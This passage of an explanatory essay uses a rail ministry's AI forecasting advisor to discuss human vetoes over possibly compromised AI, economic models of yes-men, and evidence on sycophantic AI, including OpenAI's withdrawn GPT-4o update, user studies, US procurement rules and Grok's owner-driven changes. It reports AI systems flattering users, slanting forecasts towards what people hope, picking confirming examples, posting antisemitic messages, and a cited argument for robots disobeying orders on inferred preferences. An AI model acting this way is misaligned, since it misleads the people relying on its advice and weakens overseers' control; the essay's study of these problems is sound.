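An institution that can't rule out a compromised advisor can at least keep the power to stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine would have reason to leave people that power. The machine is considering an action that is worth U to a person, where U may be negative and the machine doesn't know its exact value. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. If the person always knows whether U is positive, the expected values are:

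act immediately: E[U]

switch off: 0

let the person decide: E[max(U, 0)]

Letting the person decide is never worse than the other two, because the person stops the harmful actions and allows the good ones.

Suppose the rail software could postpone the opening by itself, and calculates a 60% chance that this would gain £10 million and a 40% chance that it would lose £10 million. Postponing immediately gains £2 million on average. Waiting for a minister who always makes the right choice gains £6 million on average. If the minister makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the postponement is good or bad, waiting gains an average of £(6 − 10e) million. That is more than £2 million as long as the minister is wrong less than 40% of the time.

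If the software is instead 95% sure that postponing is right, acting immediately gains £9 million, and waiting is better only if the minister errs less than 5% of the time. When the stakes are equal on both sides, software that is trying to help has reason to wait only if the person errs less often than it would. Software that underestimates its own chance of error will therefore see too little reason to wait.

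People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot can then serve them better by inferring their preferences from their orders, and acting on those, than by following every order literally. For example, a minister who insists on June the week before an election might, in a calmer month, have preferred to warn passengers.

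Disobeying an order helps a person only if the robot has a good model of what that person cares about. If the model leaves out something important, the robot may disobey a sensible order. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that robots should sometimes depart from orders, but should err on the side of obedience and look for signs that their model is wrong.

Both papers assume that the machine is trying to serve the person. The risk that it has been compromised can justify giving the person a veto. With the software that is 95% sure and a minister who errs 10% of the time, letting the minister decide gains £8.5 million on average, £0.5 million less than letting the software act. But if there is also a 1% chance that the software is compromised and would cause £200 million of damage, and the minister would stop it half the time, the veto saves about £1 million on average, twice what it costs.

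So the ministry can have good reason to keep a veto even if the minister's judgment is worse than the software's and no law requires human oversight. That isn't a reason to use the veto often. Since the rail advisor only advises, it can obey the minister and still report that the date is probably wrong.

### Suspicion or pretext

Any AI system might be compromised, so a minister can use that possibility to reject any conclusion. An institution that accepts this excuse every time might as well not have an advisor. The institution has to ask why this conclusion is more suspicious than the advisor's other conclusions, and what the minister is doing about the suspected compromise.

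The ministry can start by asking who would gain from a false forecast. If the advisor recommended switching to a signalling supplier that had helped prepare the advisor's data, the ministry would have a specific reason to worry about manipulation. A forecast of a late opening has few obvious beneficiaries. Since people resist claims they dislike, someone trying to manipulate the ministry would often do better to tell it what it wants to hear. A ministry that fears manipulation should therefore check welcome conclusions at least as carefully as unwelcome ones.

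Officials' behavior can also show whether they believe the advisor is compromised or only want an excuse. Those who believe it is compromised stop using it for other forecasts, save the logs and tell the developer. A minister who calls the advisor compromised and quotes its encouraging passenger forecast the next day probably doesn't believe the accusation. A doubt that officials wrote down when the developer replaced the model in the spring deserves more weight than one they first raised after reading the forecast they reject.

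The ministry can then test the suspicion by running the same file through the previous version of the advisor and a system from another developer, and by sending an engineer to check whether the two tunnel sections lack inspection certificates. If both systems also forecast a delay and the certificates are missing, the ministry has much less reason for the suspicion. The systems could still share a flaw or rely on the same doctored progress report, but the engineer's inspection doesn't depend on trusting any of them.

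Before the tests, the minister should say which results would be enough to accept the forecast. If the minister says that no result would be enough because a clever system could pass any test, that may be true, but it is an argument against using the advisor for any important decision.

Proof that the advisor was compromised would give the ministry reason to disregard the 80% forecast, but it wouldn't show that the line will open on time. The ministry would have to rely on its other evidence, and if 60% of comparable lines open late, it should still book the replacement buses.

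## Why would an advisor that is overruled learn to agree?

A ministry that rejects a forecast, even for good reasons, may change the forecasts it gets later. If customers keep software that agrees with them and drop software that doesn't, developers will end up supplying software that agrees, even if nobody asks for flattery. Economists have modelled versions of this problem since the 1990s, at first for employees and newspapers. The advisors in their models often know better, but agree because it helps them win a bonus or a reputation.

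### Paid to match the manager

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) starts with a firm that needs a worker to find something out. The firm can't observe the worker's effort and has no objective measure of the report's quality. But the manager also has some evidence, so the firm compares the report with that. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) describes the rule as rewarding the worker when the report is close enough to the manager's own estimate.

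This is reasonable as long as the worker doesn't know what the manager thinks. If both have studied the same railway line, a careful worker's conclusions will usually be closer to the manager's than a lazy worker's will.

Suppose a consultant earns a bonus for estimating a line's delay to within two weeks of the director's figure, and the consultant's analysis points to 20 weeks. If the consultant knows nothing about the director's view, they should report 20, which is also their best guess of the director's figure. If the director has let slip that they expect 4 weeks, the consultant should report 4. If the consultant has only heard a rumour about the 4, and thinks it about as good a clue to the director's figure as the analysis, they should report 12.

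A director who averages the consultant's estimate of 12 weeks with their own estimate of 4 expects a delay of 8 weeks, when an honest report would have led them to expect 12. They will also be too confident, because the consultant's estimate was partly based on the director's own opinion.

The firm could drop the bonus. The worker would then have no reason to distort the report, but also less reason to work hard on it. Prendergast shows that firms may sensibly accept less effort to keep their workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that the trade-off isn't inevitable, because an optimally designed contract can secure both effort and honesty.

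A simpler remedy is for managers to keep their opinions to themselves. De Bettignies and Zabojnik find another reason to do this in a model where the worker's reward depends on the truth, so the worker gains nothing by echoing the manager. Even then, telling workers what the manager knows may reduce their own effort, though withholding it may lead them to waste time rediscovering it. The ministry can avoid most of that waste by giving an AI advisor the contractor's reports and the inspection records, but not the date the minister has promised.

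Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that firms full of yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem is in government, where such feedback is weak or absent. The point about government is fair, but Block seems to overestimate how quickly losses correct firms, since a bad forecast for a ten-year project may lose the firm no money for years.

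### How a correct warning can cost trust

An advisor may also slant its reports even when its customers want only accuracy. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), customers can't tell whether a news source is good. A good source knows the truth and reports it, while a weaker source has imperfect evidence and wants customers to think it is good. Customers judge a source partly by whether its reports fit what they already believed, just as the ministry earlier lost some trust in its advisor after a warning.

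Suppose officials think a line has a 20% chance of opening late, and that the advisor is equally likely to be perfect or to be right 85% of the time. Across 100 such lines, a perfect advisor would report "late" 20 times, and an honest but less accurate one would report it 29 times. A "late" report therefore lowers the officials' confidence that the advisor is perfect from 50% to 41%.

The weaker advisor can protect its reputation by changing some warnings to "on time". This helps it until it warns only as often as a perfect advisor would, because at that point a warning no longer reduces trust in it. By then it is suppressing 9 of its 29 warnings, although each had a 59% chance of being right. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this kind of slant can leave everyone in the market worse off.

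The effect weakens when customers learn the truth. If officials find out whether the line was late before they judge the advisor, suppressing a warning will probably show that the advisor is imperfect, because "on time" will prove wrong 59% of the time and a perfect advisor is never wrong. With these numbers, if officials learn the outcome in at least 57% of cases, the weaker advisor does best by reporting every warning. Competition between independent sources can also help, because one source may expose another's mistake.

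### When the advice is a number

The argument depends on the advisor giving one of two verdicts. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that its conclusion can reverse when the advice is an estimate. An advisor with excellent evidence will often give an estimate far from what the customer expected, whereas one with poor evidence should stay close to it, so a surprising estimate makes the advisor look expert. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, describe a similar effect in people, who may defy an instruction so that others think they are capable.

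In Cheng and Reshidi's model, a company advertises how reliable its AI is, perhaps on mathematics, and wants it to look equally reliable on the customer's question. The company decides beforehand how the AI will turn its assessments into answers, and the customer knows this policy. In their main example, an AI as good as advertised would put 97% of the weight on its own evidence and 3% on what the customer already believed. The actual AI is less reliable in the customer's field, so it should put only 30% of the weight on its own evidence.

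Suppose the model honestly estimates that a line will open 10 weeks later than the ministry expects. The company's best policy depends on how often the ministry checks answers against the truth.

| Share of answers checked | Delay the model reports, beyond what the ministry expects |
|---|---|
| None | 18 weeks |
| A quarter | 12 weeks |
| All | 11 weeks |

Here the model exaggerates, which is the opposite of sycophancy, but this assumes that the ministry checks every kind of answer equally often. Cheng and Reshidi also consider a user who almost never checks an expected answer and checks about a quarter of very surprising ones. The company then does best by moving about 85% of the model's assessments towards what the user already believed. It gains nothing from agreement itself, but it gains from avoiding checks, which tend to expose a weak model.

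Scrutinizing unwelcome conclusions more than welcome ones can therefore leave errors among the welcome ones and also make the advisor's future conclusions more welcome, at least where the unwelcome conclusions are also the surprising ones. Checking all answers equally removes the incentive to agree but leaves some exaggeration. The incentive also disappears as the advisor becomes nearly as reliable as advertised. The theoretical model describes ordinary customers less convincingly, because they rarely know how a company has trained its AI to report.

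### Usually fine, occasionally ruinous

Advisors who recommend actions can have a reason to agree even if the leader rewards good advice and punishes bad advice equally. Axelrod and Page, in *Rational sycophants and catastrophic risks* (2026), study proposals that usually succeed but are harmful on average. Suppose a proposal has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 20. The median outcome is a gain of 1, but the mean is

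0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1

Suppose the leader gives an advisor one point for advice that turns out well and takes one away for advice that turns out badly. If the proposal turns out well nine times in ten, an advisor who supports it earns 0.8 points on average, while one who objects and is overruled loses 0.8. If the leader listens and drops the proposal, the objector earns nothing because there is no outcome to judge. A selfish advisor will therefore support the proposal even if they expect it to do harm on balance.

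The leader will have trouble noticing that an advisor supports harmful proposals. Suppose another advisor supports only proposals with a 1% chance of losing 20, which are worth 0.79 on average. That advisor has a 95% chance of five successes in a row, but the advisor who supports the harmful proposals has a 59% chance of the same record. If the leader initially thought an advisor was equally likely to be either kind, five successes would raise the chance that it was the good kind to only 62%.

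*Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2026) lists the Challenger launch, the Vietnam War and General Motors' decision to keep a flawed ignition switch among the study's examples. The model requires failure to be rare. Challenger fits well because the launch was likely to succeed, but Vietnam fits less well because many analysts thought the bombing would probably fail. Axelrod also suspects that sycophancy contributed to Russian and American leaders' optimism about attacking Ukraine and Iran. The model shows how that could happen, but it isn't evidence that it did.

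Axelrod and Page advise leaders not to reward or punish advisors for outcomes, but to judge the depth and coherence of their advice. They also recommend a formal step in which leaders consider the worst case. Their advice about outcomes is in tension with Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, in which seeing outcomes keeps sources honest. It could also bring back Prendergast's problem, since leaders may find an argument more coherent when it supports what they already think.

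The ministry could instead make the penalty match the damage. An advisor who lost 20 points for a loss of 20 would average −1.1 points for supporting the proposal, and so would object. But few advisors could afford a fine that large.

Asking an advisor for a probability and scoring it has limited value. An advisor who puts the risk of disaster at 0% when it is 10% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.01, so only a very long record would expose them. The formal worst-case step seems more useful because it makes the advisor state how bad the outcome could be and how likely it is before anyone decides.

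### What the minister hopes and what the minister expects

Gentzkow and Shapiro's news sources lean towards what their customers already believe, while the AI in Egorov and Sonin's *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026) leans towards what people would like to believe. The AI knows more than the user about some relevant fact. It aims both to be accurate and to make users think they are well off, and the second aim gives it a reason to shade its answers towards good news.

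Users who expect this can correct for part of it. If the rail advisor always took eight weeks off its estimates, officials who knew that could add them back and recover the original figures. But the AI in the model also changes its answers less when the facts change. If the rail advisor reports "a short delay" both when the evidence points to 10 weeks and when it points to 30, even an official who distrusts the report can't tell from it which delay to expect.

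Users who underestimate how much the AI slants its answers to please them mistake the slant for information, so their political preferences begin to distort their factual beliefs. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) uses a similar distinction between wary and naive users to explain why sycophantic advice distorted choices less than most experts had predicted.

Egorov and Sonin find that the slant matters most when preferences and prior beliefs diverge, and least when they coincide. A plausible reason is that a minister who wants a June opening but privately fears a delay has more to gain from reassurance than one who already expects June. False reassurance could talk the worried minister out of a correct belief.

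In this model, better-informed users receive more informative and less slanted advice, which gives the ministry another reason to keep collecting its own evidence. Suspicion is less reliable protection, because it helps users interpret the AI's messages but can also make those messages worse.

Egorov and Sonin also show how to detect the slant without knowing the truth, by varying a user's stated preferences and stated beliefs separately. The ministry could run the forecast on four versions of the project file, changing only what the minister hopes for and what officials expect, instead of running it twice, with and without the June announcement. The forecast may legitimately shift a little with the officials' expectations, because they might know something about the line. But the minister's hope is hardly evidence, so if mentioning it lowers the chance of delay from 80% to 65%, the advisor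 is probably slanting the forecast to please the minister.

### How a refusal reaches the developer

An employee usually knows when the boss has rejected a report, but an AI system can't learn from an override in later training if its developer never hears about it. These models apply to an AI developer only if whether its system's advice is accepted affects the system's training or sales.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can create the same incentive as Prendergast's bonus. If an official marks an unwelcome forecast as unhelpful, the training rewards the advisor's next version for matching the official's opinion. Cheng and Reshidi note that OpenAI partly blamed short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, for the sycophancy of an update it withdrew.

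Sales can have the same effect without any training. Suppose ministries renew 90% of contracts in a year when the advisor's main forecast was welcome and 70% when it was unwelcome. An honest advisor gives unwelcome forecasts 60% of the time and an agreeable one 20% of the time, so their average renewal rates are 78% and 86%. If each starts with 100 customers, after five years the honest advisor has 29 left and the agreeable one has 47, even if neither developer understands why.

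The possibility of a refusal can also distort advice before anyone refuses. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an advisor who recommends one of several projects to someone who may reject them all. Both want the best project, but the advisor gives no weight to what the other person could gain by doing nothing. When doing nothing is moderately attractive, the advisor favours projects that look better, even if a different one would be better for both of them. A developer that earns a fee only when the ministry builds something would be in much the same position.

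The pressure to agree also depends on institutions finding out late, or never, whether the advice was right. A developer that sells hurricane forecasts gains little by pleasing its customers, since they will know within days if a forecast was wrong. A rail ministry that renews the developer's contract in March can't yet check the forecast for a line due to open in June. It may never find out whether a line was worth building, or what would have happened if it had followed the advice it rejected.

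Finally, the customer must be unable to tell agreement from accuracy, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's market. Scored forecasts and the test with four files help an institution that wants the truth tell the two apart. Because a minister can recognise flattery and still accept it, these checks help less when he has already decided and wants a report to justify his decision, as Pillar believed the Bush administration did over Iraq.

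An override doesn't have to count against the advisor. If the minister keeps the June date because breaking the promise would do too much harm, officials can still wait until the line opens to rate the forecast on its accuracy and decide on the contract. The developer would then have no reason to make the next forecast more agreeable, though it would if officials marked the forecast down on the day they read it.

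## Are AI developers being pushed toward models that please their users?

An official who marks a forecast as unhelpful affects later forecasts only if the developer trains its models on such ratings. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trained a model on user ratings in the spring of 2025, and the result was so agreeable that the company withdrew it within days. Dissatisfied customers can also influence a developer by leaving or by writing conditions into a contract, and owners and governments can order a change.

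The evidence that developers are being pushed this way is uneven. People tend to prefer approval to criticism, but the broadest experiment so far found no demand for models that agree with users more than they already do. The US government has put conditions on the answers it will pay for, though it isn't clear that any model has changed as a result.

### How ratings come to reward agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company refines a model that has already learned from example answers. The company gives the model a prompt, scores its responses, and adjusts it so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The company decides how much each signal counts.

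Users' ratings can reward flattery even when users don't want it. Suppose officials mark an answer as helpful whenever it matches what they already think, and they are right 70% of the time. Their marks will reward correct answers on 70 questions in 100, so a developer who checks the marks will find them useful on the whole. But on the other 30, where the ministry most needs an advisor, the marks will reward answers that repeat the officials' mistakes.

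How much harm this does depends on whether the other signals can tell a true answer from a false one. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of honest but unwelcome answers and 80% of agreeable but wrong ones, and the developer combines this with a quality score:

reward = w × quality score + (1 − w) × thumbs-up rate

On an arithmetic problem, the quality score might be 1 for the honest answer and 0 for the wrong one. The honest answer then earns more unless thumbs ratings make up over five-sixths of the total. On a forecast for a railway line that hasn't opened, the grader can hardly tell which answer is better and might give the honest one 0.55 and the agreeable one 0.45. The agreeable answer then earns more if thumbs ratings make up over a third of the total. The same training could therefore keep a model accurate at arithmetic while teaching it to agree with users' railway forecasts.

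### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory of past conversations and used fresher data. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

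OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

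The trial with users could not have settled whether the model pleased people too much, because a model with that fault would score well on a test of whether people are pleased. The testers' unease was too vague to prove anything, but it was a good reason to look further before the launch.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. This early assessment covers several changes made at once, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed. It is still the best evidence that users' disapproval can affect a model's behavior through training, since it comes from the company that trained the model and had no reason to invent the fault.

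The episode also shows some limits of this pressure. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted that it had paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. An answer that earns a thumbs-up today may annoy the same person by the end of the week. OpenAI reversed the update after four days, which it would hardly have done if its customers wanted only agreement.

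### Do people prefer an AI that takes their side?

The most direct evidence that models please their users comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2026 *Science* paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They asked 11 models questions about personal conduct, and the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did.

The overall 49% figure combines three sets of questions. On ordinary requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was about 48 points higher. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum. The human rate for these posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. When people described harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a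 document, the models endorsed 47% of them. The overall figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, since it is close to the average of 48, 51 and 47.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that did one or the other. Those who talked to the endorsing AI rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

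Across the experiments, participants also rated the endorsing AI's replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6 to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. Some called it objective or fair when it had only repeated their own view. In one experiment the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

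The experiments had no neutral AI for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore show that people prefer approval to disapproval, which is a weaker finding than that people prefer flattery to sober advice. Participants also only said that they would use the AI again, which doesn't show that they would.

### More confident and no nearer the truth

An AI can mislead people by agreeing with them even if everything it tells them is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, people stated a guess and their confidence in it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence meant to fit the rule.

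Many people guess that the numbers go up by two. If they next see 8-10-12, they learn nothing, because it fits both their guess and the real rule. Seeing 2-8-14 would show them that the guess is wrong.

| How the AI chose its sequences | People who found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Under instructions to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
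| Under instructions to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary model found the rule about as rarely as those whose AI was told to confirm their guess, and both groups became more confident. In another group, whose AI was told to praise people but not how to choose sequences, 11.8% found the rule. This suggests that the choice of sequences did more harm than warm language did.

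The same thing could happen with railways. Suppose an official is 50% sure that new signalling systems make lines open late. The official asks the advisor about past projects, and it lists four late lines that had new signalling. If the official thinks each example is twice as likely when the theory is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 1:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94%. But if the advisor chose the examples because they fitted the theory, it could have found four whether or not the theory was true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the official should still be only 50% sure.

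Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let d₀ be the evidence people start with and d₁ an example that the AI draws to fit whatever guess they state. For any hypothesis h, the average belief across people who don't realise this is

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

As people see more examples, each becomes surer of whatever they happened to guess, but the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth. This can happen even if none of them is biased.

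The experiment used an abstract puzzle with little at stake. It is also uncertain why the ordinary model favoured confirming examples. Training on user ratings may have caused this, or the model may have treated a user's guess as a request for examples that fit it. The study is evidence that agreement does harm, but it didn't measure whether people preferred the ordinary model, so it isn't evidence that customers demand agreement.

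### An experiment that points the other way

Conlon and Schwardmann studied a much wider range of decisions. They gave 1,500 participants tasks from a set of 30, such as forecasting a company's earnings, dividing money between savings and shares, or deciding how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI for a few minutes before deciding or decided right away.

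The AI was sycophantic, as about 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, which is roughly a fifth of the gap between the two groups without AI (about one standard deviation). It also made people somewhat more accurate on questions with a correct answer. A plausible reason is that the other 38% of the considerations included things people hadn't thought of.

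The researchers also gave some participants an AI instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The supporting share rose to 77%, and these participants ended up about as far apart as those who had used no AI. The more sycophantic advisor therefore did little harm compared with having no advisor, but its users lost almost all the benefit of an ordinary one.

To see whether developers were making their models more sycophantic, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing reasons, but sycophancy showed no significant trend after 2024. The version with extra instructions was more sycophantic than any of the 102.

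People didn't prefer the more sycophantic chatbot either. After each conversation, they chose whether to use the same chatbot or a different one in a later conversation, knowing that the choice might count. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to keep the more sycophantic version. That difference could be due to chance, but the margin of error rules out all but a very small preference for the more sycophantic version. People also found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

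### Why the studies differ

The three studies gave people different tasks and compared different things.

| Study | What people discussed | Comparison | Measure of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Whether they had behaved well in a conflict | An endorsing AI with a critical one | Stated intention to return |
| Batista and Griffiths | The rule behind a number sequence | An ordinary AI with others that chose examples differently | None |
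| Conlon and Schwardmann | Thirty decisions, many about money | An ordinary AI with no AI, and with a more sycophantic one | Choice of the same or a different chatbot |

Whether users prefer a pleasing answer probably depends a great deal on the task. Someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly has their self-respect at stake, and the AI has few facts to add. Someone forecasting a company's earnings for a bonus wants to get the number right, and the AI may be able to help. A rail minister's question resembles both cases, because it has a factual answer but the minister's promise depends on that answer.

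The findings about demand are compatible if people like agreement only up to a point. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred approval to disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable AI with a very agreeable one and found that people didn't want the extra agreement. They suggest that developers may already have found the level users like best.

If so, developers have little commercial reason to make their models more sycophantic, but they may also have little reason to make them less so. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't offer anyone an AI that was less agreeable than usual, so their experiment can't show whether a developer would lose customers by selling one. The results from Cheng and colleagues suggest the developer might, at least among people who want advice about their personal lives.

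### When the customer is an institution

These studies observed individuals using a chatbot for a few minutes, not institutions deciding whether to buy an AI system or renew a contract. The claim that a developer loses institutional customers by giving them bad news therefore rests on economic models and analogies with individuals. The renewal rates in the earlier example were illustrative, and real contracts might show no gap.

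Institutions could put more or less pressure on developers to please them than individual customers do. The person who signs a ministry's contract may never read a forecast and may choose an advisor on its price and test scores, which would protect an honest developer. But the purchasing office may also ask the rail directorate whether the system was useful, and the directorate may remember mainly that the system embarrassed the minister.

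Researchers could test whether developers are being pushed to please users by comparing contracts for equally accurate advisors, some of which gave more unwelcome forecasts than others. If those advisors' contracts were renewed less often, accuracy couldn't explain the difference. Governments already hold much of the data, but officials would also have to record which forecasts they had disliked, which most would find uncomfortable.

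### What the US government will buy

Of the institutions that buy AI, the US government is the easiest to study because it publishes its demands. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on AI purchasing. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes his explanation that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), uses milder language. It directs agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate its answers in favour of dogmas such as diversity, equity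 and inclusion (DEI). If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the system.

Defenders of the order can point to real errors. According to the order, one major model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when asked for pictures of them, because its developer had put DEI ahead of accuracy. Customers who object to such changes are asking for the truth. The order also leaves private buyers free to choose what they like. If agencies applied its first principle evenly, it would forbid sycophancy, since a model that tells officials what they hope to hear is not truthful.

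Officials decide what counts as a breach, and the order's examples of bias all come from one side of American politics. It lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that distort AI. Researchers disagree about how much either explains, but a labour department asking why some applicants get fewer interviews needs an advisor that can report the evidence on both sides. A cautious developer might train its model to avoid the subject.

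In December 2025 the government's budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Its memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to ask vendors for a summary of each model's training, risks and test results. Agencies may also ask for the system prompt and the results of bias tests, such as pairs of matching questions about opposing political positions. The memorandum exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to comply for those too, and it expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

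Agencies must also give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles, and vendors must provide a channel for such complaints. These complaints could be one-sided even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a model gives an agency 40 answers slanted against the government's views and 40 slanted towards them. If officials notice and report half of the first group and a tenth of the second, the vendor receives 20 complaints about answers slanted against the government's views and 4 about answers slanted towards them. The model was balanced, but a vendor that wants to keep the contract will move it towards the government's views.

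The matching questions are a better check, because they can reveal a slant in either direction. An agency that relied on them and counted both kinds of failure would put much less pressure on vendors to agree with it.

### From guidance to contract terms

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has spent 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government test a vendor's model at any time with its own benchmarks, keep those benchmarks secret, and suspend the model until the vendor fixed any problems. It would also have stopped a model from refusing the government's requests because of the vendor's own policies.

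Companies objected, and in June GSA asked for comments on a revised draft. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compared it with the March draft for the law firm Jenner & Block in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The revision dropped the ban on refusals and the explicit mention of DEI. But it required vendors to "ensure" that their models followed the principles, while the March draft had required only commercial efforts. The government could still keep its benchmarks secret unless it used a finding of bias to penalise a vendor.

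Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer can't train a model to pass a test it hasn't seen. But a developer that doesn't know what would fail may also avoid anything that could offend the customer. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections in August, including to the principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

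GSA issued the clause for new contracts on 1 October, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA had made some of the changes that industry groups wanted. The clause was due to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

Some critics think the government is asking for too little. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, objected that the December memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little to examine existing contracts. If Hickok is right, the rules may put less pressure on developers than their wording suggests, but they would also do less to catch biased models.

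According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft kept a ban on using government data, including officials' prompts and the model's answers, to train or improve the vendor's models. This would limit one kind of pressure, because a vendor that obeyed the ban couldn't use a forecast that an official disliked in its next round of training. Officials could still complain, and the vendor could respond by changing the system prompt or writing new training examples of its own. The draft also required vendors to report changes that might make a model more biased or less truthful, generally within seven days of identifying them. Those reports would help an agency that wanted honest advice.

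These texts show that a large buyer has tied payment to the political character of a model's answers. They don't show whether any developer has changed its model in response, or whether any such change made the answers more accurate or just more pleasing.

### When the owner objects

An owner can change a model without waiting for ratings or contracts. In July 2025 a user asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok's answer was polarisation driven by misinformation. Musk publicly apologised for an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day a new version's answer was low fertility rates, which Musk had publicly worried about for years.

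The New York Times described this exchange in September 2025 and also asked successive versions of Grok a set of political questions. The owner's influence was visible but imprecise. By mid-July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, while about a third had moved to the left.

Musk argues that Grok should be politically neutral and seek the truth, and that models trained on news and internet text pick up the biases of the people who wrote it. That concern is reasonable and resembles the case for the executive order. The question about civilisation also has no agreed answer, so the new reply wasn't clearly less accurate than the old one. But nothing had happened overnight to make low fertility a bigger threat, so Musk's displeasure explains the change much better than new evidence does.

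The same month, after xAI revised Grok's instructions to make it blunter and more engaging, the chatbot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The company apologised and blamed instructions that had, among other things, told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering, which led it to echo some of its worst users.

Governments can also give developers orders. China's 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In the American guidance, Vought suggests that agencies ask vendors about any changes they made to comply with another government's regulations. Ministries outside the United States have the same reason to ask what a vendor changed to satisfy the US government.

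An owner's order is the most direct route, and the Grok case is good evidence that it works. But it doesn't necessarily make a model more agreeable to users, because a model adjusted to suit its owner may give everyone the same slanted answer. The rail ministry's test with four versions of the project file would miss this slant, because the forecast wouldn't depend on what the minister hoped. To detect it, the ministry would have to compare the forecast with one from another developer's model or wait for the outcomes.

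### What developers do about sycophancy

Developers say they don't want sycophantic models. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also tells them to avoid it.

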